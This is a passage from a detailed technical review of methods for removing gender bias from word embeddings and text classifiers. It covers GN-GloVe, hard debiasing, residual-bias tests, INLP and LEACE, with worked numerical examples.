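The leanings follow the news vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied, where "nurse" and "receptionist" were among the twelve occupations furthest towards "she" and "captain" was among the twelve furthest towards "he". The cosine of "nurse" is 0.99 with "receptionist" and 0.09 with "captain". Deleting the gender coordinate leaves (0.8, 0.1), (0.7, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.8), and the cosines become

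cos(nurse, receptionist) = (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2) / (0.806 × 0.728) = 0.99

cos(nurse, captain) = (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8) / (0.806 × 0.806) = 0.25

"Nurse" has moved slightly towards "captain", but "receptionist" is still by far the closer word.

The same holds in general. For two vectors u and v of length 1, the cosine splits into a gender part and a remainder:

u · v = (u · g)(v · g) + u⊥ · v⊥

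Deleting the gender direction g from two word vectors removes only the product of their projections on g from their similarity. In the news vectors, the average occupation had an absolute cosine of 0.08 with g, so for two such words the product is 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064, on a similarity scale from −1 to 1. Two words with projections of 0.3 would lose only 0.09. This is why Gonen and Goldberg say that most word pairs keep their old similarity "almost by definition".

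GN-GloVe trains new vectors instead of editing old ones, so this arithmetic does not apply to it directly. But its training keeps the ordinary GloVe objective, so words used in similar contexts, such as "nurse" and "receptionist", should still end up close together in the neutral part, w(a).

### Gonen and Goldberg's tests

Gonen and Goldberg measured how much gender information remains after each method. For hard debiasing, they compared the word2vec news vectors before and after editing. For GN-GloVe, they compared the vectors that Zhao and colleagues had released with ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same copy of Wikipedia. A word's "original bias" is its projection on the direction from "she" to "he" in the undebiased vectors.

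They started with the 50,000 most frequent words in each set, then dropped words with capital letters, digits or punctuation, words longer than 20 characters, and the gendered words on each method's lists. This left 26,189 words for hard debiasing and 47,698 for GN-GloVe. The association tests in the last three rows below used the full vocabulary.

| Test | word2vec, original | word2vec, hard-debiased | GloVe, original | GN-GloVe |
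|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy, 1,000 most biased words | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation of original bias with biased neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same correlation, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Accuracy of a classifier trained to recover original gender | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Names with career and family words (p-value) | not reported | 0 | not reported | 0.000077 |
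| Names with mathematics and arts words (p-value) | not reported | 0.00016 | not reported | 0.00031 |
| Names with science and arts words (p-value) | not reported | 0.0467 | not reported | 0.0064 |

Gonen and Goldberg tested clustering by running k-means, which sorts vectors into groups by closeness, on the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words, without gender labels. If gender had no effect on how the words were arranged, about half of them would land in the group matching their gender lean. With GN-GloVe, 856 of the 1,000 did.

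Gonen and Goldberg define a word's bias by neighbours as the share of its nearest neighbours that originally leaned male. After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". For professions, bias by neighbours accounts for about 63% (the squared correlation) of the variation in original bias in GN-GloVe, compared with 67% in ordinary GloVe. Hard debiasing reduced the share from 56% to 37%.

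Gonen and Goldberg used a classifier (a support vector machine) to recover gender from the vectors. They trained it on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000. It made about 139 errors with GN-GloVe, compared with 54 with ordinary GloVe. Hard debiasing raised the number of errors from 70 to about 445.

The last three tests use WEAT, the word association test, with people's first names as the gendered words. Gonen and Goldberg chose names because the debiasing methods deal directly with words such as "girl" and "brother". All six p-values are below 0.05, the usual threshold, so the associations are unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between 0 and 0.000077 has no practical meaning, because 0.000077 corresponds to one of the 12,870 ways to split a test's sixteen words into two groups of eight.

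A p-value does not measure the size of an association, and Gonen and Goldberg give no results on these three tests for vectors that have not been debiased. Wang and colleagues later ran the tests on GloVe. For mathematics and the arts, the effect size was 0.55 in ordinary GloVe, which could be chance (p = 0.14), and 1.21 in GN-GloVe (p = 0.006), so GN-GloVe's training seems to have strengthened the stereotype on this test. Hard debiasing reduced the effect size to 0.07. For career and family, the effect size was 1.81 in ordinary GloVe, 1.82 in GN-GloVe and 1.55 in hard-debiased GloVe.

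The table is better for comparing each method with its own baseline than for comparing the methods with each other, because they started from different vectors and different texts. Their vocabularies also differ in size, so the 5,000 most biased words make up about a tenth of one and a fifth of the other.

### With or without the gender coordinate

Gonen and Goldberg do not state whether their tests excluded w(g), the coordinate GN-GloVe uses to store gender information. If they kept it, they could have recovered gender from w(g) itself, so their results provide little evidence about the neutral part of the vectors. If they removed it, their results show directly that the supposedly neutral part still contains gender information.

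Wang and colleagues ran the clustering test on both versions of GN-GloVe, and on hard-debiased GloVe trained on the same text.

| Clustering accuracy | 100 words per gender | 500 words per gender | 1,000 words per gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GN-GloVe, full vector | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| GN-GloVe, w(a) only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 88.5% |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 59.0% | 62.1% | 68.1% |

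The middle column matches the size of Gonen and Goldberg's test. Both GN-GloVe scores in it are well above their 85.6%, so it is unclear from this comparison which version they used. The words with the strongest male and female associations can still be separated almost perfectly using the neutral part alone. Deleting w(g) made a clear difference only when the test included more weakly biased words.

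Hard debiasing looks much better in Wang and colleagues' test than in Gonen and Goldberg's, with a clustering score of 62.1% instead of 92.5%. Part of the reason may be that Wang and colleagues used GloVe, but their score for hard-debiased word2vec, 74.3%, was also lower than Gonen and Goldberg's. Unlike Bolukbasi and colleagues, they did not rescale the vectors to length 1. Clustering scores evidently depend a good deal on such choices.

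A low clustering score is also weaker evidence than a high one, because k-means tends to split words along whatever difference is largest. If vectors varied a little with gender and a lot with formality, k-means would separate formal from informal words and score near 50% for gender, even though a classifier trained to predict gender could still do so accurately.

### Stereotype or meaning

Some of the gender information that Gonen and Goldberg recovered from debiased vectors may be part of the words' meaning, although they conclude that debiasing is "mostly hiding the bias". The five most female-leaning words in their news vocabulary were "petite", "mums", "bra", "breastfeeding" and "sassy". "Mums" is female by definition but was missing from the lists of gendered words. A vector for "breastfeeding" that carried no information about women would represent the word poorly.

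Topic can also be mistaken for gender. The 500 most male-leaning words included "rookie", "training_camp", "journeyman" and "teammates". Several of these are common in sports reporting, which presumably mentions men more often than women. Any useful set of vectors should place sports words close together. A program that separates them from words about clothes and childcare will get a high score for recovering gender, even if it has only recognised the topics.

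The problem is probably worse for GN-GloVe, because its two lists contain only a little over 220 gendered words each. Kumar and colleagues exempted 47,912 words from debiasing when they sorted the same vocabulary of 322,636 words. These include first names and words such as "beard" and "bikini", but also function words and strings with non-alphabetic characters. First names probably remained in Gonen and Goldberg's test of GN-GloVe. The filters removed only 2,302 of the 50,000 words, and Wang and colleagues describe the GloVe vectors as uncased, so a filter for capital letters would not catch names. Debiasing has not failed if a classifier can tell that "mary" is a woman's name.

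The test on professions largely avoids this objection, since being a nurse or a captain does not depend on gender. In that test, GN-GloVe lowered the correlation only from 0.820 to 0.792, which is the best evidence in the paper that it leaves stereotypes in place. However, it is not obvious that the correlation should be zero. Kumar and colleagues count "midwife" as a proper neighbour of "nurse" because the two jobs are alike. If "midwife" also leans female in the original vectors, it will raise the correlation even if the vectors are fair.

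### Whether a classifier would use it

Gonen and Goldberg's classifier learned from examples labelled by gender. An abuse filter learns from posts labelled as abusive or harmless, and is likely to rely on gender only if gender helps predict those labels. The 96.53% accuracy therefore shows how much gender information is available to a classifier, but not how much a given classifier will use. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a program trained on biased hiring decisions could learn to favour men based on stereotyped words in a CV, even without data on the applicant's gender, but they did not train such a program.

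The coreference results of Wang and colleagues show that word vectors can be easier to separate by gender and still produce less biased output. K-means clustering separated the full GN-GloVe vectors by gender with 100% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for hard-debiased GloVe. Yet on the harder type of WinoBias sentence, the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 12.0 points for the system with GN-GloVe and 19.7 for the one with hard-debiased GloVe.

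Strong debiasing differs from hard debiasing only in how it treats gendered words such as "he" and "she", so both have the same clustering score of 62.1%. But the coreference gap with strong debiasing was 10.4 points, about half the gap with hard debiasing. At least in coreference, a system's bias therefore also depends on the vectors of gendered words, which the clustering test leaves out.

### Later methods aimed at residual bias

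Several teams responded by designing methods that also change the positions of neutral words relative to one another, and three of these teams used GN-GloVe as a baseline.

Wang and colleagues suspected that word frequency distorts the gender direction. To check, they doubled the sentences containing "boy" in the training text and retrained GloVe. The length of the difference between the vectors for "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman". Their method, Double-Hard Debias, therefore removes one more direction before hard debiasing. The candidates are the directions along which the vectors vary most, because earlier research had linked these to word frequency. The program tries each candidate, hard-debiases the result, clusters the 500 most male and 500 most female words, and keeps the candidate that gives the lowest clustering accuracy.

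This brought the clustering score for those 1,000 words down to 55.5%. The figure is partly circular, because the method chooses its direction by minimising the same score on the same words. With 1,000 words per gender, half of which were not used to choose the direction, the score was 59.5%. On WinoBias, the gap was 7.7 points for the harder sentences and 0.9 for the easier ones, compared with 10.2 and 6.7 for GN-GloVe's neutral part.

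However, names were still almost as strongly associated with career or family words as after hard debiasing. The effect size was 1.53 (p = 0.0002), compared with 1.55 for hard debiasing and 1.81 for undebiased GloVe. Vectors can therefore have a near-random clustering score and still contain a strong stereotype elsewhere.

RAN-Debias, by Kumar and colleagues, moves each neutral word individually, balancing three terms. Repulsion pushes the word away from neighbours that are close to it because of gender. Attraction keeps it near its original position to preserve its meaning. Neutralisation reduces its projection on the gender direction. Attraction has a weight of 6/8, and the other two have 1/8 each.

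To decide which neighbours are close because of gender, they calculate what share of the original similarity disappears when the gender direction is deleted:

β = (cosine before deletion − cosine after deletion) / cosine before deletion

They also built a bias score, GIPE, from β. For each neutral word, they found the share of its 100 nearest neighbours for which β exceeds a threshold, then took a weighted average of these shares over all neutral words. With a threshold of 0.03, ordinary GloVe scored 0.115, hard-debiased GloVe 0.069 and RAN-Debias 0.040. GN-GloVe scored 0.142, worse than ordinary GloVe, and it was also worse at the two higher thresholds.

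GIPE misses some of what Gonen and Goldberg described. In the invented example above, the other two coordinates already make "nurse" and "receptionist" similar, so their β is only about 0.001 and GIPE would not count "receptionist" as a biased neighbour. The score also favours RAN-Debias, whose repulsion term uses β directly.

The ranks of individual neighbours are easier to interpret. Kumar and colleagues list where certain words fall among the neighbours of "nurse", with rank 1 for the closest:

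| Neighbour of "nurse" | GloVe | Hard-debiased GloVe | GN-GloVe | RAN-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 25 | 144 | 237 | 97 |
| mother | 27 | 71 | 127 | 144 |
| housekeeper | 29 | 54 | 28 | 152 |
| girlfriend | 32 | 74 | 60 | 178 |

GN-GloVe moved "woman" much further from "nurse" than the other methods did, but "housekeeper", a job with the same stereotype, stayed about as close to "nurse" as before. Gonen and Goldberg described this pattern. The gender coordinate, w(g), may contribute to it, since Kumar and colleagues used the released vectors and do not mention deleting that coordinate. Training pushes "woman" towards one end of w(g), away from most occupations, while "nurse" and "housekeeper" may have similar values.

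On SemBias, the word-pair test, RAN-Debias chose the stereotyped pair about as rarely as GN-GloVe (1.1% of items versus 1.4%) but chose the correct pair less often (92.8% versus 97.7%). On the harder WinoBias sentences, the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical scores was 0.4 points with RAN-Debias and 20.5 with GN-GloVe. Compared with GloVe, RAN-Debias lowered the stereotypical score from 76.2 to 61.4 and raised the anti-stereotypical score from 46.0 to 61.8.

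In *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation*, Shin, Song and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to re-encode each GloVe vector as 300 numbers, 5 for gender and 295 for other meaning. A second network is trained to predict the 5 gender numbers from the other 295, while the encoding is adjusted to make those predictions fail. This targets any gender information that can be recovered from the 295 numbers, whereas hard debiasing and GN-GloVe target only a vector's projection onto a gender direction. For each neutral word, the system then generates a counterpart with the opposite gender and places the final vector halfway between the two.

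Shin and colleagues tried several variants. In the linear one, a word and its counterpart should differ along the average male–female difference. The kernel variant allows more complicated relations. The linear variant got all 440 items right on SemBias, which tests whether vectors can tell gender-defined words such as "waitress" from stereotyped ones such as "nurse". These included the 40 items with unseen pairs, on which GN-GloVe had scored 75%. The kernel variant did worse than GN-GloVe on SemBias, with 92.0% overall and 62.5% on the unseen pairs. But it had the least residual bias of the methods Shin and colleagues compared on Gonen and Goldberg's clustering and profession tests, which measure how well the vectors mix male and female stereotypes.

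Their association tests used masculine and feminine words instead of names. For career and family, the effect size was 1.64 for GN-GloVe, 1.61 for GloVe and −0.09 for the linear variant. For mathematics and the arts, it was −0.17 for GN-GloVe and 0.49 for GloVe, so GN-GloVe appeared to reduce the stereotype that it had strengthened in the test by Wang and colleagues. The choice of gendered words probably explains much of this disagreement, which supports Gonen and Goldberg's decision to use names.

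**Adversarial debiasing**, an older method, also trains vectors against a second network, which predicts each word's projection on the gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg expected it to leave as much residual bias as the methods they tested, because it relies on the same definition of bias, but they did not test it. *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* (Kenna, 2021) did, on a very small scale, with word2vec vectors for the 1,312 words that occur at least twice in the text of *Metamorphosis*. Clustering accuracy was 99.4% before debiasing, 88.9% after hard debiasing and 66% after adversarial debiasing. The correlation between original bias and biased neighbours fell from 0.884 to 0.693 after hard debiasing and to 0.431 after adversarial debiasing.

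These results only suggest that the expectation was too pessimistic. The 400 "most biased" words in the clustering test made up almost a third of the vocabulary, so many of them may have had little bias to begin with. The adversarial vectors also had 750 more passes through the text than the others, and Kenna does not report a control that had the extra training but not the adversarial debiasing. The experiment did not include GN-GloVe.

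None of these four papers repeats the test in which Gonen and Goldberg trained a classifier to recover gender. That is the most direct test of whether gender information remains, and GN-GloVe did poorly on it, so it is still uncertain how well the newer methods remove this information.

### How many directions carry gender

Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, tried deleting more than one direction from GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors. They computed the principal components of the differences between paired words such as "he" and "she", which are the directions that account for the most variation among those differences. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variance, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for more than 93%. These percentages apply only to the differences between gendered pairs. Gender accounts for a much smaller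 part of the variation across the whole vocabulary.

Deleting the first component reduced direct bias, the average projection of neutral words on the gender direction, almost to zero in all three sets of vectors. Deleting any other single component had a negligible effect. This follows almost directly from the arithmetic, since a word has no projection on a direction once its component along that direction is removed. The result confirms that the first component and the usual gender direction are nearly the same.

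WEAT associations behaved differently. They fell more slowly, sometimes rose again as Kresin and colleagues deleted more components, and did not depend strongly on any single one. The formula for WEAT suggests why. For vectors of length 1, a word's association with gender is its dot product with the difference between the average male and the average female attribute word:

s(w) = w · (average male vector − average female vector)

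Deleting the first component removes only the part of the difference between the male and female averages that lies along it. About half of the variance among gendered pairs lies in other directions, so the averages can still differ there, and neutral words can still be closer to one than the other.

Kresin and colleagues did not test GN-GloVe, but their finding is relevant to its design. The penalty on neutral words, J_E, uses one average difference between male and female words in w(a). A neutral word's vector can be perpendicular to that average difference and still be closer to the male or female words along other directions.

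Removing more components also damages the vectors. Words moved further from their original positions, on average, with every component that Kresin and colleagues removed, and they kept fewer of their original neighbours overall. Some of the lost neighbours may be stereotyped, but the measure does not separate these from neighbours that share a word's meaning. Kresin and colleagues found that no single number of components was best to remove for every set of vectors and every bias measure.

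## How a classifier picks up gender after debiasing

Gonen and Goldberg showed that a program trained on gender labels could predict gender from debiased word vectors, but a text classifier trains on other labels and might never use that information. To test this, Prost and colleagues trained occupation classifiers on GloVe vectors before and after debiasing. With hard debiasing, the classifiers treated men and women less equally than with the original vectors. Strong debiasing, which also neutralises words such as "he" and "she", reduced the inequality. They did not test GN-GloVe, but their explanation of these results is relevant to it.

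### Occupation classifiers with frozen vectors

Prost and colleagues used 397,340 short online biographies from the collection of De-Arteaga and colleagues. Each biography contains 18 to 194 words and punctuation marks and is labeled with one of 28 occupations. The dataset also records each subject's gender. They used about 70% of the biographies for training and 15% for the final test.

The classifier looks up a 100-dimensional GloVe vector for each word and passes the vectors to a recurrent network, which processes the text in both directions. An attention layer takes a weighted average of the network's outputs, using weights that depend on the text. The last layers turn this average into a score for each occupation. The word vectors are kept fixed during training, so training cannot undo the debiasing.

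For comparison, Prost and colleagues also kept plain GloVe and "scrubbed" the biographies by deleting explicit gender words such as pronouns. They froze each trained classifier, then trained a simple linear model, called a gender probe, to predict the subject's gender from the layer just before the occupation scores.

| Input | Occupation accuracy | TPR gap | Gender probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
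| GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| GloVe, scrubbed text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Strongly debiased GloVe | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

With hard-debiased vectors, the average gap between men and women was 11.9 percentage points, 31% larger than with plain GloVe. The four inputs ranked in the same order on the gap in true negative rates, which are calculated from people outside a given occupation.

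Strong debiasing shrank the gap as much as scrubbing did but lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, compared with 1.4 for scrubbing. Prost and colleagues attribute the difference to scrubbing removing pronouns from the sentences, whereas strong debiasing keeps them and gives "he" and "she" a shared vector that still marks a pronoun.

Neither treatment removed gender completely. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) reports that always guessing the more common gender is 53.5% accurate on a version of the same biographies, so 66% is still well above guessing. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained gender classifiers directly on scrubbed text and got similar accuracies, 65.5% with word counts as input and 68.2% with a neural network. Words that are not explicitly gendered must therefore carry some of the signal.

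### How hard debiasing can make gender clearer

Prost and colleagues attribute the larger gap to hard debiasing's effect on the neutral words in a text. These words have small components along the gender direction, some male and some female, which partly mask the signal from gendered words such as "she". Hard debiasing removes these components but keeps those of the gendered words, so a classifier can detect the gender signal more easily.

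In an invented example, a biography has 100 words. Five are gendered and each has a projection of +0.3 on the gender direction if the subject is a woman, or −0.3 if the subject is a man. The other 95 are neutral, with random, independent projections that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.2. The average projection of all 100 words then consists of

signal = 5 × 0.3 / 100 = 0.015 (or −0.015 for a man)

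noise = 0.2 × √95 / 100 ≈ 0.0195

The signal is 0.77 times the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, the average has the correct sign about 78% of the time. Hard debiasing sets the projections of the 95 neutral words to zero, so the sign is then correct every time, even though the gendered words have not changed.

Neutral words also mask the signal from gendered words in actual biographies. Prost and colleagues calculated the average projection of each biography's words onto the gender direction in plain GloVe, with negative values meaning male. Men's biographies averaged −0.166 and women's −0.138, but both groups varied so much that they overlapped heavily. Gendered words alone separated the groups clearly, with a boundary at zero. About 95% of the words were neutral, and these alone averaged −0.159 for men and −0.148 for women, again with much overlap. The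 small difference between these two averages means that neutral words carry a weak gender signal, so deleting their gender components removes that signal as well as the noise that masks the gendered words.

The equalise step of hard debiasing probably also helps a classifier pick up gender. After this step, the two words of each pair differ only in the sign of their gender component, so a network can separate the words in every pair along one direction, using zero as the cut-off. This follows from the formula, but Prost and colleagues did not test it separately.

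The masking explanation accounts for the direction of the result better than its size. The example assumes a plain average, but an attention layer can give "she" more weight than the neutral words around it, so debiasing would help such a network less in finding the gender signal. The gender probe also improved only from 86% to 88%, a small change to explain a gap that grew by almost a third.

Prost and colleagues also tested the two steps of strong debiasing separately:

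| Vectors | Occupation accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 |
| Projection of all words only | 81.5% | 0.103 |
| Equalisation of pairs only | 81.7% | 0.080 |
| Both (strong debiasing) | 81.7% | 0.069 |

In this test, equalisation replaced both words of a pair with their average, so "he" and "she" became the same vector. Equalisation alone reduced the gap. Projection deleted the gender direction from every word but left "he" and "she" different in other directions, and the gap rose to 0.103. Masking cannot explain this rise, because projection removes the gender component from gendered and neutral words alike.

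That rise may be due to chance. Prost and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, but Saillenfest and Lemberger trained an occupation classifier five times on nearly the same biographies and report a spread of 0.006 around their average gap. They used other vectors and a slightly different gap measure, so their spread is only a rough guide. It suggests that a change of 0.012 could be chance, and that the rise of 0.028 after hard debiasing is less likely to be.

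### What this implies for GN-GloVe

None of these experiments used GN-GloVe, so the following is inferred from its training objective. A classifier should find gender very easily in the full GN-GloVe vector because training pushes male and female words to opposite ends of the gender coordinate, w(g), as Zhao and colleagues intended. In finished vectors, this coordinate can reach 2 and −2.

If the five gendered words in the example were at those limits and the neutral words still varied by 0.2, the signal would be 0.1 and the noise 0.0195, so the average would almost always reveal gender. Even if the neutral words varied five times as much, the average would reveal gender about 85% of the time. Unlike hard debiasing, GN-GloVe also lets neutral words keep stereotypes in w(g), so a classifier could pick up "nurse" and "she" from the same coordinate.

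Deleting w(g) removes this signal but may leave a weaker one, since "he" and "she" can still differ in the neutral part, w(a). The difference in w(a) may be small, because training can store much of the gender information in w(g). But neutral words would probably mask it less than they do in plain GloVe, because GN-GloVe's training shrinks their gender components in w(a), much as hard debiasing does.

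The ablation suggests a remedy that nobody in these studies tried, which is to delete w(g) and then give both words in each gendered pair the average of their neutral parts. A classifier with frozen vectors could then no longer distinguish "he" from "she", though it could still use other words that correlate with gender.

### Bias from the training labels

A classifier can also learn a gender bias from its training labels, even if the word vectors have none. Suppose the training set contains biographies of 100 nurses, 90 of them women, and 100 surgeons, 15 of them women. Nurses outnumber surgeons 90 to 15 among the biographies with "she", and surgeons outnumber nurses 85 to 10 among those with "he". Any classifier that can tell the pronouns apart will do better in training if it counts "she" as evidence for nursing. If the rest of a male nurse's biography fits both occupations equally well,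 the classifier will label him a surgeon.

A classifier can pick up gender even if the vectors for "he" and "she" contain no stereotype, as long as the two vectors differ. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained one occupation classifier on word counts alone, so no pretrained word vectors could have introduced bias. Its gender gap was 0.203, compared with 0.184 for classifiers that used fastText vectors or the language model BERT. In all three, the classifier's advantage for women in an occupation correlated strongly with the share of women in it (0.88 to 0.90).

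Ravfogel and colleagues also ran an experiment on race instead of gender. They trained a network to tell happy tweets from sad ones. Half of the tweets were happy, and half were in African American English, with the rest in Standard American English. The researchers changed only the proportion of each dialect among the happy and sad tweets.

| African American English among happy tweets | Accuracy | TPR gap |
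|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 0.19 |
| 60% | 78% | 0.29 |
| 70% | 81% | 0.38 |
| 80% | 84% | 0.45 |

The gap more than doubled even though every row used an encoder (the part of the network that turns a tweet into a vector) from the same earlier training. Accuracy also rose, because dialect had become a useful clue to the label. Skewed labels were not the only source of the gap, since it was already 0.19 when dialect gave no clue to the label.

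*Finding Good Representations of Emotions for Text Classification* (2018), a thesis that tried debiased vectors in a text classifier, attributes classifier bias mainly to unbalanced labels and small data sets. It gives this as the reason for one of its methods, not as a finding.

### When training can change the vectors

Labels matter even more when the embedding layer, the table of word vectors, is trainable. Take a simple classifier that averages a text's n word vectors and multiplies the average by a weight vector θ to get a score for "nurse". For each biography, gradient descent changes the vector of every word in it by

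learning rate × (y − p) × θ / n

where y is 1 for a nurse and 0 for a surgeon, and p is the probability of "nurse" that the classifier currently gives. Suppose that p starts at 0.5 for everyone, that all biographies are equally long and that each contains one pronoun. Over the 200 biographies above, the values of (y − p) add up to

"she": 90 × 0.5 − 15 × 0.5 = 37.5

"he": 10 × 0.5 − 85 × 0.5 = −37.5

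"She" moves towards θ and "he" moves away from it by the same amount. Even if strong debiasing had given both words the same starting vector, one pass through the training data would separate them. The same would happen to GN-GloVe vectors with w(g) removed. Freezing the embedding table would prevent this, and so would merging the two pronouns into a single entry.

Gender swapping balances the labels by adding a copy of each biography with the genders exchanged. Each pronoun then has 100 nurses and 100 surgeons, so both sums become zero. In this simplified case, the labels no longer lead the classifier to separate "he" from "she".

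### Erasing gender from whole texts

Other methods remove gender from the vector of a whole text, after the classifier has combined the word vectors. They aim to prevent any linear classifier, which multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results, from predicting gender better than guessing. These methods need a gender label for each text they learn from, while hard debiasing and GN-GloVe need only lists of gendered words.

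Ravfogel and colleagues call their method iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It starts by training a linear classifier to predict gender from the text vectors. If u is that classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, INLP deletes the component of each text vector x along u:

x_new = x − (x · u) u

Deleting the gender classifier's direction from the vectors makes that classifier useless, but another one can often find gender in a different direction. INLP therefore trains a new classifier on the edited vectors, deletes its direction too, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing. Hard debiasing applies nearly the same formula once, using a direction from a few word pairs. Ravfogel and colleagues tested both ways of choosing directions by deleting ten from GloVe. A linear classifier still sorted words by gender bias with 80.7% accuracy when the directions came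 from hand-picked pairs, but with only 54.4% accuracy when INLP had found them.

For the biographies, they trained each gender classifier on people from one randomly chosen occupation, because a classifier can predict gender within an occupation, such as nursing, even when it can't across the whole data set. INLP removed up to 100 directions from word counts, 150 from summed fastText vectors and 300 from BERT's vectors.

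| Text representation | Accuracy before and after INLP | TPR gap before and after | Correlation of gap with women's share, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 | 0.894 → 0.670 |
| FastText | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 | 0.896 → 0.425 |
| BERT | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 | 0.883 → 0.470 |

INLP halved the gap for fastText, the only static word vectors in the table, but lowered accuracy by five points. These gaps are not comparable with those of Prost and colleagues, who averaged the absolute gaps. Ravfogel and colleagues squared the gaps, averaged them and took the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. For two occupations with gaps of 0.02 and 0.20, the plain average is 0.11 and the root mean square is 0.14.

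LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, needs only one step. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear classifiers cannot beat a constant guess exactly when all groups have the same average vector. For two genders it is therefore enough to make the average man's biography and the average woman's biography coincide. If d is the difference between the two averages, m is the overall average and S is the matrix that records how the coordinates vary together, the edited vector is

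x_new = x − [d · S⁻¹(x − m)] / [d · S⁻¹d] × d

The fraction is the amount of d to remove from each text. Dividing by S accounts for correlated coordinates, so the edit changes the vectors as little as possible.

A simpler version leaves out S and deletes the component along d. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared this single projection with 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbours less, but INLP gave better scores on the WEAT association test.

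### Why linear erasure leaves a gap

Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT vectors of the biographies. This reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and occupation accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the occupation classifier to the edited vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1% but the gap rose to 0.158. Refitting cancelled about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap, even though no linear classifier could predict gender from those vectors across the whole training set.

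The nurses and surgeons above show how both can be true. Suppose a score averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, whatever their gender. Since 86% of the women and 11% of the men are nurses, women average 0.86 and men 0.11, so the score reveals gender. Subtracting 0.75 from every woman's score makes the averages equal. Female nurses then average 0.25 and male nurses 1. The score no longer reveals gender overall, but it does among nurses, and the TPR gap compares women and men in the same occupation.

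He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable for two labels and two groups. If m₁ and m₀ are a score's averages for nurses and surgeons and do not depend on gender, then

women's average − men's average = (share of nurses among women − share of nurses among men) × (m₁ − m₀)

The left side can be zero only if the occupation is equally common among women and men, or if m₁ equals m₀ and the score does not help predict occupation. When the occupation is more common in one gender, an eraser that hides gender overall must therefore either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave gender detectable among people with the same task label.

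He and colleagues tested this on images rather than text, using LEACE to erase one facial attribute while another served as the task label. In all four models they tested on faces, the erased attribute could still be recovered among images with the same task label. They also propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each task label, much as INLP trains on one occupation at a time.

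Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, found that removing gender from text vectors can also remove task signal. They built training sets in which 90% of the men and 10% of the women were professors. Removing gender with LEACE left only 7% of the squared covariance between the text vectors and the label "professor", a measure of the linear signal for that occupation. Their method, SPLICE, preserves this covariance while hiding gender from linear classifiers.

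On all 28 occupations, with a BERT model they had fine-tuned for the task, LEACE was less effective than in the original paper. It reduced the gap from 14.2 percentage points to 12.1, or to 13.1 if they retrained the last layer. SPLICE had similar results, reducing the gap to 12.4 and 13.3. They also proved that linear methods deleting the same directions all lead to the same predictions once a linear classifier is retrained without a penalty on large weights. A more careful edit along those directions therefore cannot make such a classifier fairer.

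Neural networks with additional layers can also detect gender information that a linear classifier cannot. After INLP, a small neural network still sorted GloVe words by their original gender bias with 85% accuracy, so Ravfogel and colleagues limit their claim to linear classifiers. Saillenfest and Lemberger found 96.3% after LEACE, and 98.6% when they predicted gender from BERT vectors of the biographies. The recurrent network of Prost and colleagues is also nonlinear, so erasing linear gender information from its word vectors would not necessarily stop it from using gender.

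Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, is designed to make the whole distribution of men's vectors match that of women's, not just their averages. On BERT vectors, the version that kept 350 of 768 dimensions reduced a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender to 67.4%. The occupation gap fell from 0.156 to 0.104, and occupation accuracy fell from 79.5% to 72.7%. With only 50 dimensions kept, gender was almost impossible to predict (54.1% accuracy) and the gap was 0.082, but occupation accuracy was also only 54.1%.

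## Debiased vectors in abuse classifiers tested with template sentences

Park and colleagues trained abuse classifiers with ordinary and hard-debiased word vectors and compared how they handled sentences about men and women. The debiased vectors helped little on their own, and the gap in false positives between sentences about men and sentences about women grew in all three neural networks. Swapping male and female words in the training tweets worked far better. The debiased vectors were the word2vec news vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues edited and published, so the results are only indirect evidence about GN-GloVe.

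### How template tests work

Ordinary test posts are poorly suited to measuring gender bias because they come from the same collection as the training posts and share its imbalances. If most of a collection's tweets that mention women are sexist, a classifier that flags the word "woman" will do well on its test tweets. Real posts about men and women may also differ in topic, length and tone, so unequal error rates could have causes other than gender.

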